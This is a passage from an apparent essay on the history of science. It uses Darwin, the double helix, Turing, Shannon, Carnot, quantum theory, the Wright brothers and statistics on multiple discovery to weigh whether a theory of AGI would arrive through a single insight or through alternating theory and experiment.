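According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin dropped his first theory, which was about reproduction, in September 1838 after reading Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*. Malthus argued that human numbers can quickly outgrow the food supply, so competition keeps them down. Darwin applied this to plants and animals, as the American Museum of Natural History's *A Theory by Which to Work* explains. More are born than can live, so those with a useful difference, such as a thicker coat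 in a cold place, tend to survive and leave more offspring. In his notebook for 28 September, reproduced in the Friends of Charles Darwin's *28-Sep-1838*, he compared the pressure to "a hundred thousand wedges" pushing well-adapted structures into gaps in nature.

Darwin's reading of Malthus on 28 September is the closest thing to a flash of insight in the record of his work. In his autobiography, quoted in Carr's *Malthus On Population* (2017), he wrote that the idea "at once struck me", but also that long observation of animals and plants had left him "well prepared" for it. Gruber's study of the notebooks supports the second remark. Teachers College, Columbia University's *A Book That Shaped Science* reports his finding that Darwin built the theory by moving from one position to the next. The New York Sun's *Howard Gruber, 82, Studied Creative Process* mentions that Gruber rejected the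 idea that creativity is like a bolt of lightning. Darwin could have had a real moment of insight that day and still have needed the previous 15 months to recognise what Malthus had given him.

Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, 21 years after he thought of natural selection. This gap is weaker evidence for slow growth than it seems, though it is often cited as such. Darwin sketched the theory in 1842 and in 1844 wrote a much longer essay, which he asked his wife to have enlarged and published if he died. Gruber thought that he held back out of fear of ridicule and persecution. Van Wyhe finds no good evidence of this, and argues that Darwin was busy with other books and began the one on species when he had finished them, as he had always intended. If van Wyhe is right, others could have judged the theory after about six years. The historian Robert Richards, however, thinks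 that Darwin still had scientific work to do, and was particularly worried about the instincts of worker insects, which leave no offspring to inherit them.

Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in South-East Asia, reached the same idea in 1858. He too had read Malthus and had spent years observing how species vary from place to place. The similarity of the two men's preparation suggests that it helped them greatly, although many other naturalists had read Malthus without reaching the idea. The idea alone was also not enough to change biology. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, had described something very like natural selection in 1831, in the appendix to a book about timber for ships, and hardly anyone noticed.

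Even Darwin's version had a large gap, because he didn't know how inheritance works. If offspring blended their parents' characteristics, a useful new difference would fade within a few generations. Biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1900. From 1924 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used it to calculate how quickly a given advantage would spread, and by the 1940s biologists had combined heredity and natural selection in one general theory. A complete theory of AGI should predict as well as explain. By that standard, Darwin's insight started a theory that other people finished about a century later.

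### The double helix

James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge in early 1953, and the last part was very quick. On 28 February Watson was at his desk, moving around cardboard shapes of the four bases, the chemical units that carry the genetic message. He noticed that adenine paired with thymine made the same overall shape as guanine paired with cytosine. Because the pairs were equally wide, they could fit in any order between two regular outer chains. Within about a week he and Crick had a complete model, and *Nature* published their short paper on 25 April.

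Watson and Crick had done almost none of the experiments themselves. By 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine, which the base pairing in their model explained. At King's College London, Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling had taken X-ray photographs of DNA fibres. Their pictures and measurements pointed to a helix that repeats every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), with bases stacked 3.4 ångströms apart, so each turn holds ten of them. Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson one of the photographs in January. In February Crick received a report containing her measurements, and he inferred from the symmetry she described that the two chains run in opposite directions.

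Watson and Crick had built an earlier model in late 1951, with three chains and the bases pointing outwards. Franklin saw at once that it couldn't hold the amount of water she had measured. In February 1953 the American chemist Linus Pauling, probably the best model-builder alive, published another three-chain structure that was also wrong. His skill didn't make up for lacking the King's College data. Even with the data, Watson at first paired the bases wrongly because textbooks printed the wrong forms of two of them. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared his office, corrected him. Franklin was also close to the answer, and her draft from mid-March describes a helix of two chains, though without the pairing of bases.

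The discovery of DNA's structure gives considerable support to the one-insight view. A single recognition turned scattered facts into a theory within days. The theory immediately suggested how genes copy themselves, since each chain determines the other, and Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl confirmed this mechanism in 1958. But the insight was small and exact, and nobody could have had it without the measurements. It also concerned an object that already existed in every cell, so experimenters could photograph it before anyone understood it.

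### Computability and information

The strongest cases for a sudden theory come from mathematics. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that would decide whether any statement in formal logic is provable. To show that no such method exists, someone first had to define "mechanical method" exactly. Alan Turing, then 23, defined it in Cambridge. He later recalled having the main idea while lying in a meadow in the summer of 1935, and he had a draft by the following April.

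Turing started from what a human clerk does when calculating on paper. The clerk looks at a few symbols at a time, has a limited number of states of mind, and follows a rule that fixes what to write and where to look next. Turing reduced this to a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. He then showed that a single universal machine could imitate any other machine if that machine's rules were written on its tape. He also proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a particular symbol. If Hilbert's method existed, a machine could use it to determine this, so the method can't exist.

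In 1936 Alonzo Church at Princeton reached the same negative answer as Turing using a quite different definition of calculation, and Emil Post in New York described a process very like Turing's. All three drew many of their tools from Kurt Gödel's work of 1931. Their definitions cover exactly the same calculations, which is the best evidence that they capture something real. None of them needed an experiment, and the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory did so in Manchester in 1948.

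That year Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He measured the information in a source of messages by how unpredictable they are. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin gives one bit of information per toss. A coin that comes up heads nine times in ten gives only 0.47 bits, because people can usually guess the result. Shannon then proved that every noisy channel, such as a telephone line, has a maximum rate for sending information reliably. A good enough code can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any rate below that maximum, but no code can do so above it.

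Shannon had written about the problem in a letter in 1939 and worked on secret codes during the war before he published the paper that looked sudden to its readers. Two earlier Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, had measured information in simpler ways in the 1920s, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had a similar measure in 1948. Shannon needed few new experiments partly because engineers had been building communication systems since the telegraph, about a century earlier, so he already knew which features mattered.

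Both theories arrived almost complete because each defines a mathematical object and then proves things about it. Once the definition was right, the proofs confirmed it. If general intelligence is an object of this kind, someone might define it next year by reasoning alone, and these two theories would be precedents for a complete theory coming from one insight.

One reason to doubt that a theory of general intelligence closely resembles these theories is that researchers have not converged on a definition of intelligence, as they did on a definition of computation. Church, Turing and Post defined computation in different ways, but their definitions cover exactly the same functions. The definitions of intelligence that Wang and Goertzel use can rank the same two machines in opposite orders.

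Turing's machine also has unlimited tape and time, so his theory covers what a machine can calculate eventually, but not what it can calculate with limited time or memory. Computer scientists began a systematic theory of those limits in the 1960s. Its central problem, P versus NP, is whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers posed it in 1971 and still had no accepted answer fifty years later. Shannon's theorem similarly proves that excellent codes exist without showing how to build practical ones, and engineers did not come close to his limit with usable codes until 1993. If Wang is right that intelligence is mainly a matter of coping with too little time and knowledge, a theory of AGI is more like this slower work on limited resources and practical codes. Hutter's AIXI is an exact definition like Turing's, and it also leaves out limits on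 time and memory.

Finally, a mind has to suit the world it lives in. Turing's definition is the same in any universe, but using Shannon's formula requires the actual probabilities of the messages, which somebody has to measure. Shannon did this for English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text, and estimated that each letter carries roughly one bit. A theory of intelligence might likewise combine a short formula with many facts about which patterns the real world contains, and those facts would have to come from observation rather than from a definition.

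### What one idea added

The table gives the dates of the key idea and the finished theory, as defined earlier, for each of the six theories. Several of the dates for key ideas depend on what the discoverer remembered later.

| Theory | Already on hand | Key idea | Finished theory | Confirmation | Who else was close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | Maxwell's theory; failed searches for the ether wind, 1887 and 1903 | Spring 1905, after seven or more years of work | June 1905 | Measurements of fast electrons, from 1908 | Lorentz, Poincaré |
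| General relativity | Curved geometry; Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds | 1907 | 25 November 1915 | Mercury, 18 November 1915; eclipse, 1919 | Hilbert |
| Natural selection | Malthus; observations of species | September 1838 | 1844 essay; book in 1859 | 1920s to 1940s, with genetics | Wallace, Matthew |
| Double helix | Chargaff's ratios; Franklin's X-ray work | 28 February 1953 | March 1953 | Copying experiment, 1958 | Franklin, Pauling |
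| Computability | Hilbert's question, 1928; Gödel, 1931 | Summer 1935 | 1936 | Proofs in the paper; three definitions agree | Church, Post |
| Information theory | Nyquist and Hartley, 1920s; telegraph and telephone | Early 1940s, no single date | 1948 | Proofs in the paper | Wiener |

The moments of insight were mostly real, and they count in favor of the one-insight view. Special relativity took about five weeks to work out after its key idea, and the double helix took about one. Few people were involved, and employing them cost little. A forecaster in 1904 probably could not have predicted that the physics of space and time would change the following year.

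In four of the six cases, the discoverers committed themselves to a wrong theory before they found the right one: Einstein's emission theory, his 1913 equations, Darwin's account of reproduction and the three-chain model of DNA. Each time, they learned from the wrong theory what the right one had to do. In three of these cases, the famous idea came after the wrong theory. In general relativity it came first, in 1907, and Einstein needed several more ideas before he had the right equations.

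Deutsch could accept all this, because he only has to claim that the preparation for AGI is finished and the last idea is missing. We might be where physics was in early 1905, before Einstein published special relativity.

If so, we should expect AGI research to look something like physics did then. Lorentz had equations that gave the right answers and lacked only the right interpretation of them. Chargaff had exact ratios that nobody could explain. Several people were within a step or two of each theory. Deutsch, however, describes a field that had made no progress in sixty years. Such a field may well need a great idea, but none of these six histories suggests it would need only one.

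The scaling law is probably the closest thing AI has to Lorentz's equations, because it works well but has no agreed explanation. Someone who found the principle behind it might do for neural networks what Einstein did for moving charges. That would support the one-insight view, but it would be awkward for Deutsch, because the insight would be about the kind of machine he thinks is the wrong place to look.

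## How did theory and experiment take turns in the slower cases?

Thermodynamics, quantum theory and aerodynamics each took decades to develop, and the people working on them often got stuck until somebody built or measured something. By contrast, Einstein built no apparatus for relativity, and Turing had no computer to study. The three slower cases are natural precedents for the co-development view. They are hand-picked, like the famous cases of sudden insight, but they show how the process works and what it requires.

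### Heat engines

Thermodynamics is the best model we have for a complete theory of AGI, and it arrived long after the machines it explains. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of English mines from 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense the steam, and air pressure pushed the piston down. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of fuel. James Watt kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He patented this design in 1769, 55 years before anyone published a theory of how much work heat can do, according to the dates in Yamamoto's *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science*.

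In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve them almost by chance. He wanted to know whether engines could be improved forever, and whether air or alcohol vapour would produce more work than steam from the same heat. Engineers already had what he called a complete theory of machines driven by water, wind or muscle, which let them predict every case from general principles. He wanted laws for heat engines that would let them predict how heat would affect any body. AGI researchers would similarly like to predict how a design will behave.

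Carnot began with the working steam engine, where heat enters the steam at the furnace and leaves it at the condenser. He concluded that a hot body is useless without a cold one, and that heat can do work wherever it passes from hot to cold. He compared this to a waterfall, whose power depends on how much water falls and how far.

He then imagined an ideal engine that wastes nothing and can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. If someone had an engine that got more work from the same heat, they could use part of that work to run the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the hot body, and still have work left over. The two engines together would produce work from nothing, for ever. Carnot ruled this out because it contradicted the laws of mechanics and because every attempt at perpetual motion had failed. So no engine can beat the ideal one,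 whatever substance it uses, and the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures.

Carnot reached this result by reasoning, so a supporter of the one-insight view could fairly cite him as an example. But he needed the steam engine to formulate the question. Heat also causes wind and rain, as he pointed out, but it is hard to measure how much heat goes into a storm or how much work comes out. A steam engine has a hot end, a cold end, a known amount of coal going in and a measurable weight of water coming up. Its owners also pay for the coal, which gives people a reason to ask how little coal the engine needs.

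He also made a serious mistake. Like most physicists of his time, he thought heat was a substance, called caloric, that engines move but don't use up. If that were true, the condenser would receive as much heat as the furnace supplied, just as all the water that goes over a fall reaches the bottom. He was uneasy about this, and remarked that many experimental facts seemed almost inexplicable under the theory of heat at the time.

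*Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (de Oliveira, 2025) recounts that Carnot's book attracted little attention for two decades. The exception was Émile Clapeyron, who put the theory into mathematical form in 1834. His equations contained an unknown function of temperature that had to be the same for every substance. He asked experimenters to determine it precisely, for instance by studying how sound travels through gases at different temperatures. Without the theory, they would have had no reason to look for it.

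In the 1840s Julius Robert Mayer and James Joule established that heat and work can turn into each other at a fixed rate. In Joule's best-known experiment, falling weights turned paddles in a tank of water, and he measured how much the water warmed. An engine must therefore turn some of its heat into work, so Carnot was wrong about caloric. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius saw that the rest of Carnot's theory could be kept. De Oliveira splits Carnot's principle into two claims, of which Clausius dropped the first, that the heat leaving an engine equals the heat entering it, and kept the second, that the ratio of work to heat depends only on the two temperatures the engine works between.

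The limit follows in a few steps. Call the heat an ideal engine takes in Q₁, the heat it gives to the condenser Q₂ and the work it does W. Since energy is conserved, W = Q₁ − Q₂. By Carnot's surviving claim, Q₂/Q₁ depends only on the two temperatures. Now let a second ideal engine run on the heat that the first one gives out. The ratio for the pair is the product of the two separate ratios, and this can hold for every choice of temperatures only if each ratio is itself one number for the colder body divided by one for the hotter. Those numbers define absolute temperature, which scientists measure in kelvins (K). The largest fraction of its heat that any engine can turn into work is therefore

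W/Q₁ = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

For a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 293 K (20 °C), the maximum efficiency is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Even a perfect engine would release the other 79 per cent of the heat to the condenser.

Builders could now see which variables mattered. Changing from steam to alcohol vapour at the same two temperatures does not change the limit, while heating the boiler to 453 K raises it to 35 per cent. Carnot had left open whether heat does more work in falling from 100°C to 50°C or from 50°C to 0°C. The formula gives limits of about 13 and 15 per cent, so heat can do slightly more work in the lower fall.

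Clausius published 138 years after Newcomen's engine. Much of the delay was avoidable, since almost no one read Carnot's book for a good part of that time. But an early reader would still have needed Joule's measurements to know which parts of the book were right.

### Quantum theory

In quantum theory, physicists had no machine to explain. They were trying to account for increasingly exact measurements of light and matter.

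One set of measurements concerned the light inside a hot cavity, and how its energy is spread over different frequencies. Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula in 1896 that fitted well at first. In 1900, experimenters in Berlin extended their measurements to wavelengths beyond 20 and later 50 thousandths of a millimetre, where, as *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) describes, Wien's formula clearly failed. Heinrich Rubens, one of the experimenters, told Max Planck about the new results on a Sunday visit on 7 October. Planck presented a better formula twelve days later. In modern notation, the energy density at frequency ν and temperature T is

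u = (8πhν³/c³) × 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here c is the speed of light, k is a constant that converts temperature into energy, and h is now called Planck's constant. At high frequencies the exponential is so large that subtracting 1 makes almost no difference, and the formula becomes Wien's. At low frequencies it becomes 8πν²kT/c³, which matched the new data. Planck had a formula that fit both ends of the spectrum before he could derive it. In December he found a derivation, which worked only if the oscillators he imagined in the cavity exchanged energy in lumps of size hν.

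Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, argues that Planck was responding to low-frequency data that didn't fit Wien's formula, which worked well at high frequencies. Many textbooks say instead that he was trying to prevent an "ultraviolet catastrophe", the infinite energy that older physics predicts at high frequencies, but Paul Ehrenfest only introduced that phrase in 1911. So Planck started from a mismatch with data, not from a paradox he could have found by reasoning alone. Older physics could fully explain the same data, so nobody could have guessed where they would lead.

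In 1905 Einstein proposed that light itself comes in lumps, or quanta, of energy hν, where h is Planck's constant and ν is the light's frequency. This explained why the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal by ultraviolet light doesn't depend on the light's brightness. He also predicted that an electron's maximum energy would be hν − P, where P is the work needed to get it out of the metal. As the American Physical Society explains, a graph of this energy against frequency should then be a straight line whose slope is Planck's constant, which Planck had obtained from the radiation of glowing cavities.

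The American physicist Robert Millikan thought the equation had to be wrong and spent about ten years on the measurements. According to the American Physical Society, he called a particle theory of light "quite unthinkable" in a 1912 lecture, because particles seemed unable to explain how light waves cancel and spread. In his Nobel lecture, *The electron and the light-quant from the experimental point of view* (1924), he recalled that the measurements confirmed the equation in 1914, "contrary to my own expectation", and gave h to within about half a per cent. But in 1924 he still considered light quanta far from established.

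Einstein next explained a discrepancy that Lord Kelvin had warned about in April 1900. A gas such as oxygen, whose molecules have two atoms, takes only about five-sevenths as much heat to warm as theory predicted. The molecules should vibrate as well as move and spin, but Einstein explained in his 1907 paper on heat capacity that at ordinary temperatures a collision rarely carries even one quantum of the energy needed to start a vibration. Explaining a third phenomenon with the same constant h was better evidence for quanta than another exact fit to the first would have been.

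Niels Bohr worked backwards from known results in 1913. Hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, and physicists already had a formula for them but no reason for it. Bohr allowed the electron only certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a binding energy of

W = 2π²me⁴/(h²n²)

where m and e are the electron's mass and charge. An electron that drops to a lower orbit emits light whose frequency, multiplied by h, equals the difference in energy. In modern units the energy is 13.6/n² electronvolts, so a drop from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.9 electronvolts, which is hydrogen's red line.

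Capellmann (2016), in *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927*, points out that Bohr was free to choose one factor of a half to get the right answer, and calls all the physical assumptions incorrect. This seems too harsh, because physicists kept Bohr's rule linking frequency to a difference in energy, and Millikan lists experiments on many atoms that verified it. But the orbits were wrong, and theorists spent the next twelve years adding assumptions to them.

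The idea of light quanta won more support after 1922, when Arthur Compton reported that X-rays scattered by electrons have a longer wavelength than before. According to the wave theory, X-rays should make an electron vibrate and emit new waves of the same wavelength. Compton and Peter Debye each explained the change as a collision between two particles, in which the light quantum loses energy to the electron. In 1924 Bohr, who still resisted the idea, tried to save the wave theory with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater by proposing that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events, not in each one. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger tested this in 1925 by looking for the scattered X-ray and the recoiling electron from the same collision. They found that the two appeared together, as they should if every collision conserves energy.

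By then Max Born had concluded that physicists would have to rebuild their whole system of concepts. In July 1925 his assistant, Werner Heisenberg, gave up trying to describe orbits that nobody could observe and calculated instead with quantities that belong to the jumps between energy levels. These quantities determine the frequencies and strengths of spectral lines. Born and Pascual Jordan helped turn this into a general theory, and in early 1926 Erwin Schrödinger got the same results from a wave equation.

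| Step | Measurements it answered | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Planck, 1900 | Cavity light at long wavelengths | No new effect at first |
| Einstein, 1905 | Electrons knocked out of metals by light | A straight line with slope h, confirmed in 1914 |
| Einstein, 1907 | Heat capacities that were too low | Heat capacities of solids that fall towards zero in the cold, confirmed by about 1911 |
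| Bohr, 1913 | Known lines of hydrogen | The energies needed to excite atoms, confirmed over the next decade |
| Compton, 1922–23 | His own X-ray measurements | One recoiling electron for each scattered X-ray, confirmed in 1925 |
| Heisenberg and Schrödinger, 1925–26 | Spectral lines that orbits couldn't explain | Electrons that interfere like waves, observed in 1927 |

Every step began with measurements that existing theory couldn't explain, and most steps led to predictions that somebody could test within about ten years. Heisenberg's idea was unusually sudden, but a theorist trying to reach it in 1900 would also have had to invent the problem it solved. The idea was about jumps between energy levels, which Bohr later introduced in a theory that was mostly wrong, and it built on the probabilities that Einstein assigned to those jumps in 1916.

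### Powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, began with a formula from the books they had read:

lift = k × S × V² × C

S is the area of the wing in square feet and V is the speed of the air in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took it from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The pressure coefficient k is the force in pounds that air moving at one mile per hour exerts on a flat plate of one square foot. Engineers generally used 0.005 and named it after John Smeaton, although according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, others had worked it out from his 1759 paper on water and wind power. Published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005.

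According to NASA, the Wrights designed their 100-pound 1901 glider to lift itself and a 150-pound pilot in a wind of 15 miles per hour, at an angle of 5 degrees. In that wind it barely lifted itself, and only at a much steeper angle. By the Wrights' measurements, it produced one third of the predicted lift. *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908) describes how they started with complete faith in the published data, came to doubt one thing after another, and finally "cast it all aside".

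The Wright brothers used different measurements to check the two suspect numbers, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*. From the glider's performance, they calculated a new pressure coefficient of about 0.0033. The modern value is 0.00327, so the value accepted at the time was about 50 per cent too high. To check Lilienthal's tables, they built a wind tunnel from an old grinder and scraps of wood, with balances made of hacksaw blades and wire. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* reports that they tried more than 200 wing shapes in it and studied 57 closely.

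Accounts differ on how wrong Lilienthal was. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* concludes that his tables were largely correct and that the error was in the pressure coefficient. But changing the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.0033 only cuts the predicted lift to 66 per cent of the original figure, and the glider produced just 33 per cent, so the coefficient can't be the whole explanation. Much of the remaining gap probably came from the outline of the wing. A long, narrow wing lifts better than a short, broad one of the same area, so a designer who took C from a table made for one outline would predict the wrong lift for another.

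The Wrights also tested their own results. In their wind tunnel, the force on a square plate was greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, contrary to everyone else's measurements. They reasoned that if this was right, a weather vane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart would not stay pointed into the wind. When the vane points straight ahead, each plate meets the wind at 40 degrees. If a gust turns it slightly, so that one plate is at 39 degrees and the other at 41, the greater force on the first turns the vane further away. They built the vane, and it turned away from the wind as they had predicted.

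Some problems appeared only in free flight. The Wrights steered by twisting the wings, so that one wing met the air at a steeper angle and should have risen. In free glides that wing sometimes sank, and the glider turned the opposite way from when they had flown it as a kite. This happened because the steeper angle also increased the wing's drag, so it slowed and lost more lift than the angle had added. Adding a fixed fin at the back made the glider even more dangerous. They eventually solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting.

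With the propellers, theory came first. The Wrights hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that the engineers still had only rules of thumb after a century of using propellers on ships. The brothers couldn't run a long series of trials, so they argued for months about how a propeller acts on the air until they could design one by calculation. Their first pair turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their best-known rivals had achieved.

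On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' powered machine flew four times, the last time for 59 seconds. In October 1905 they flew twenty miles. They relied on tables that listed the lift of each wing shape without explaining it. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, published a description of the thin layer of slowed air around a moving body. A theory that designers could use to calculate the lift of a whole wing followed only at the end of the First World War.

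The Wrights' work also began with a flash of insight. The magazine American Heritage describes their method of control, which they conceived before 1900, as a rare intuitive leap. They then needed about four years of work on gliders, tables and rudders to make it succeed.

### How builders and theorists correct each other

Millikan opened his Nobel lecture by saying that science "walks forward on two feet", theory and experiment, and that sometimes one goes first and sometimes the other. Theory and experiment played different roles in these three histories. People who built and used machines ran into effects nobody had thought to look for, such as an engine's need for something cold or a wing that sank when it should have risen. Careful measurement ruled out plausible but false ideas, including caloric and the coefficient of 0.005. Theory reduced the number of things worth trying. After Clausius,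 an engineer who wanted a higher limit could ignore the choice of vapour and work on the temperatures.

Wrong ideas can last a long time when nobody depends on them heavily. The coefficient of 0.005 remained in use for over a century, presumably because a windmill still turns with the wrong amount of sail. A glider can't get off the ground without enough lift. An ambitious machine is therefore a severe test of the theory behind it, even when its builders only want the machine to work.

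Theory sometimes comes before the machine, though. Engines and aircraft fit the claim by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that inventions usually precede their theories, but physicists had quantum theory before anyone made a transistor or a laser. They didn't need such devices to develop the theory because they could measure atoms. Researchers might study human and animal minds in the same way to develop a theory of intelligence, but it would be harder. Brains differ from one another, while hydrogen atoms are identical, and an experimenter can't take a living brain apart to see which pieces it needs.

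### Are AGI researchers like the Wright brothers?

In 2018 Goertzel compared AGI researchers with the Wrights. The history of flight supports his earlier reply to Deutsch that people can build a thinking machine before they have a theory of thought. But the Wrights had two advantages that AGI researchers may lack.

The Wrights had a goal that anyone could check. In their 1908 account, they wrote that the first flight was new because a machine carrying a man had raised itself by its own power, sailed forward on a level course without losing speed, and landed without being wrecked. A passer-by could have confirmed most of that. AGI researchers have not agreed on a comparable description of general intelligence. The Wrights could also measure partial success in pounds of lift. AI researchers have plenty of scores, but they disagree about whether a higher one means a system is closer to general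 intelligence, and Deutsch thinks it doesn't. The formula had plainly failed when the 1901 glider's lift fell short, but when an AI system fails a test, its builders can blame the test, the training data or the size of the system, and any of these explanations might be right.

Their trials were also cheap. In September and October 1902 they made nearly a thousand glides with one machine, while Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 on his and given up. AI researchers can run thousands of experiments on small networks, but training one of the largest systems is expensive, as Maxim's project was. The Wrights could learn about a full-sized wing from a small steel one because the same formula covered both. Scaling laws similarly let researchers predict a large network's error from smaller networks, but nobody has an equally dependable way to predict what a large system will be able to do or where it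 will fail. Lilienthal risked his own life in his gliders, while a capable AI system that goes wrong could harm people who never agreed to the trial.

Goertzel could reply that the Wrights didn't treat flight as a single quantity either, but divided it into lift, control and power and found a measurement for each. On this view, AGI researchers can do the same with memory, learning and planning, where it is easier to set measurable goals and run quick trials. This is a good reply if general intelligence divides up in that way, which Pinker would expect and Deutsch would deny. But even in an aeroplane, two parts acting together caused the sinking wing, and the Wrights found the fault because they could fly the whole machine again the next day. Builders of AGI would need to test a whole system that often, with a measure of general intelligence good enough to detect when it had failed.

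## What do studies of many discoveries show?

Relativity, the double helix, the steam engine and the aeroplane are a biased sample because they are all famous successes. Suppose a thousand scientists each have a flash of insight, ten turn out to be right, and biographers write only about those ten. Anyone who reads the biographies will conclude that great theories begin with a flash of insight, without learning that 99 per cent of the flashes were wrong. People remember Pauling's mistaken model of DNA mainly because Watson and Crick published the right one within months.

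Storytellers also leave out the preparation, as people did with Poincaré's bus, and merge separate events. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a tendency to give individuals too much credit for scientific progress. One example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atom bomb. Einstein published the relation between mass and energy in 1905. Physicists then had to do much more basic science before anyone could conceive of the Manhattan Project, which employed over 100,000 people to build the bomb. The people Kripke met had confused the key idea with the first working bomb, which came forty years later.

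The post suggests that people have this bias because our ancestors lived in small bands, where one person could be responsible for a major achievement. That is a guess, and the evidence for the bias is mostly anecdotal. To find out how discoveries usually happen, researchers have to count them, including the ones nobody tells stories about.

### Discoveries made more than once

Sociologists began by listing discoveries that several people made independently, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, collected 148 cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. Robert Merton had 261 cases by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and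 tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focused on the problem. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reasons that if technology converges like this, a second run of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

These lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made. They also can't include the discoveries that nobody made.

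The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton explains multiples differently. He treats scientific creativity mainly as a chance process of combining ideas, which logic, genius and the spirit of the age can help or constrain. Suppose many people are working on a problem, and each independently has a small chance of solving it. The number who succeed then follows what mathematicians call a Poisson distribution. If the average number of successes per problem is m, the probability of exactly k successes is

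P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With an average of one, 1,000 possible discoveries would turn out roughly like this:

| Independent discoverers | Number of discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three or more | 80 |

People make 632 of the 1,000 possible discoveries, and they make 264 of those, about 42 per cent, more than once. A historian has no way to list the 368 that nobody made, so a long list of the 264 could lead them to conclude that discovery is inevitable. Merton's claim is safer when the average is higher. If a problem attracts enough people to produce three solutions on average, the chance that nobody solves it falls to 5 per cent. The claim therefore depends heavily on his condition about investigators' attention.

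Several researchers have tried to estimate what share of discoveries are made independently more than once, and Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* compares their methods. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians and scientists in 1966, and 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current result. If they were halfway through their projects on average, this implies a rate of about 2.5 per cent per project. The survey could count only the cases that respondents had noticed and were willing to report.

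Hill and Stein had better records, because structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually deposit their results in a shared data bank before publication. This let them see when two teams had been working on the same protein without knowing it, which they found for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. But working out a protein's structure is a well-defined task, so it may be a poor guide to how new theories are discovered.

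Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014, which is about 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Michaël Bikard, who identified pairs of near-identical papers, writes that science lets several teams share the credit for a discovery while the patent system doesn't, which probably explains part of the gap. An inventor who learns of a rival's claim may drop the project, and a count of disputes would miss that case.

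At 2.5 per cent, the Poisson average is about 0.05 discoverers per possible discovery, and 95 per cent of possible discoveries are never made. That estimate is too pessimistic for great theories, because people compete hardest over the problems they consider important. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of publishing a particular idea, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody will have published it falls to 12 per cent.

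For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had described the same workable idea, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded. He found at least one rival for 105 inventions (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries, for example, independently discovered stainless steel. The proportion hardly varied between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. The main weaknesses are that Potter often had to judge whether two efforts were independent, and that everything on his list had already become famous.

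Multiple discovery is compatible with the one-insight view, though it is sometimes cited against it, because several people can each have the same sudden idea. The counts are evidence about whether the idea would arrive without one particular person. For AGI, this depends on how close the missing idea is to what researchers already study. A great many people now work on AI, so if the idea is close to their work, somebody will probably find it, and several may find it at about the same time. Deutsch thinks most of them start from a false philosophy. If he is right, very few are looking in the right place.

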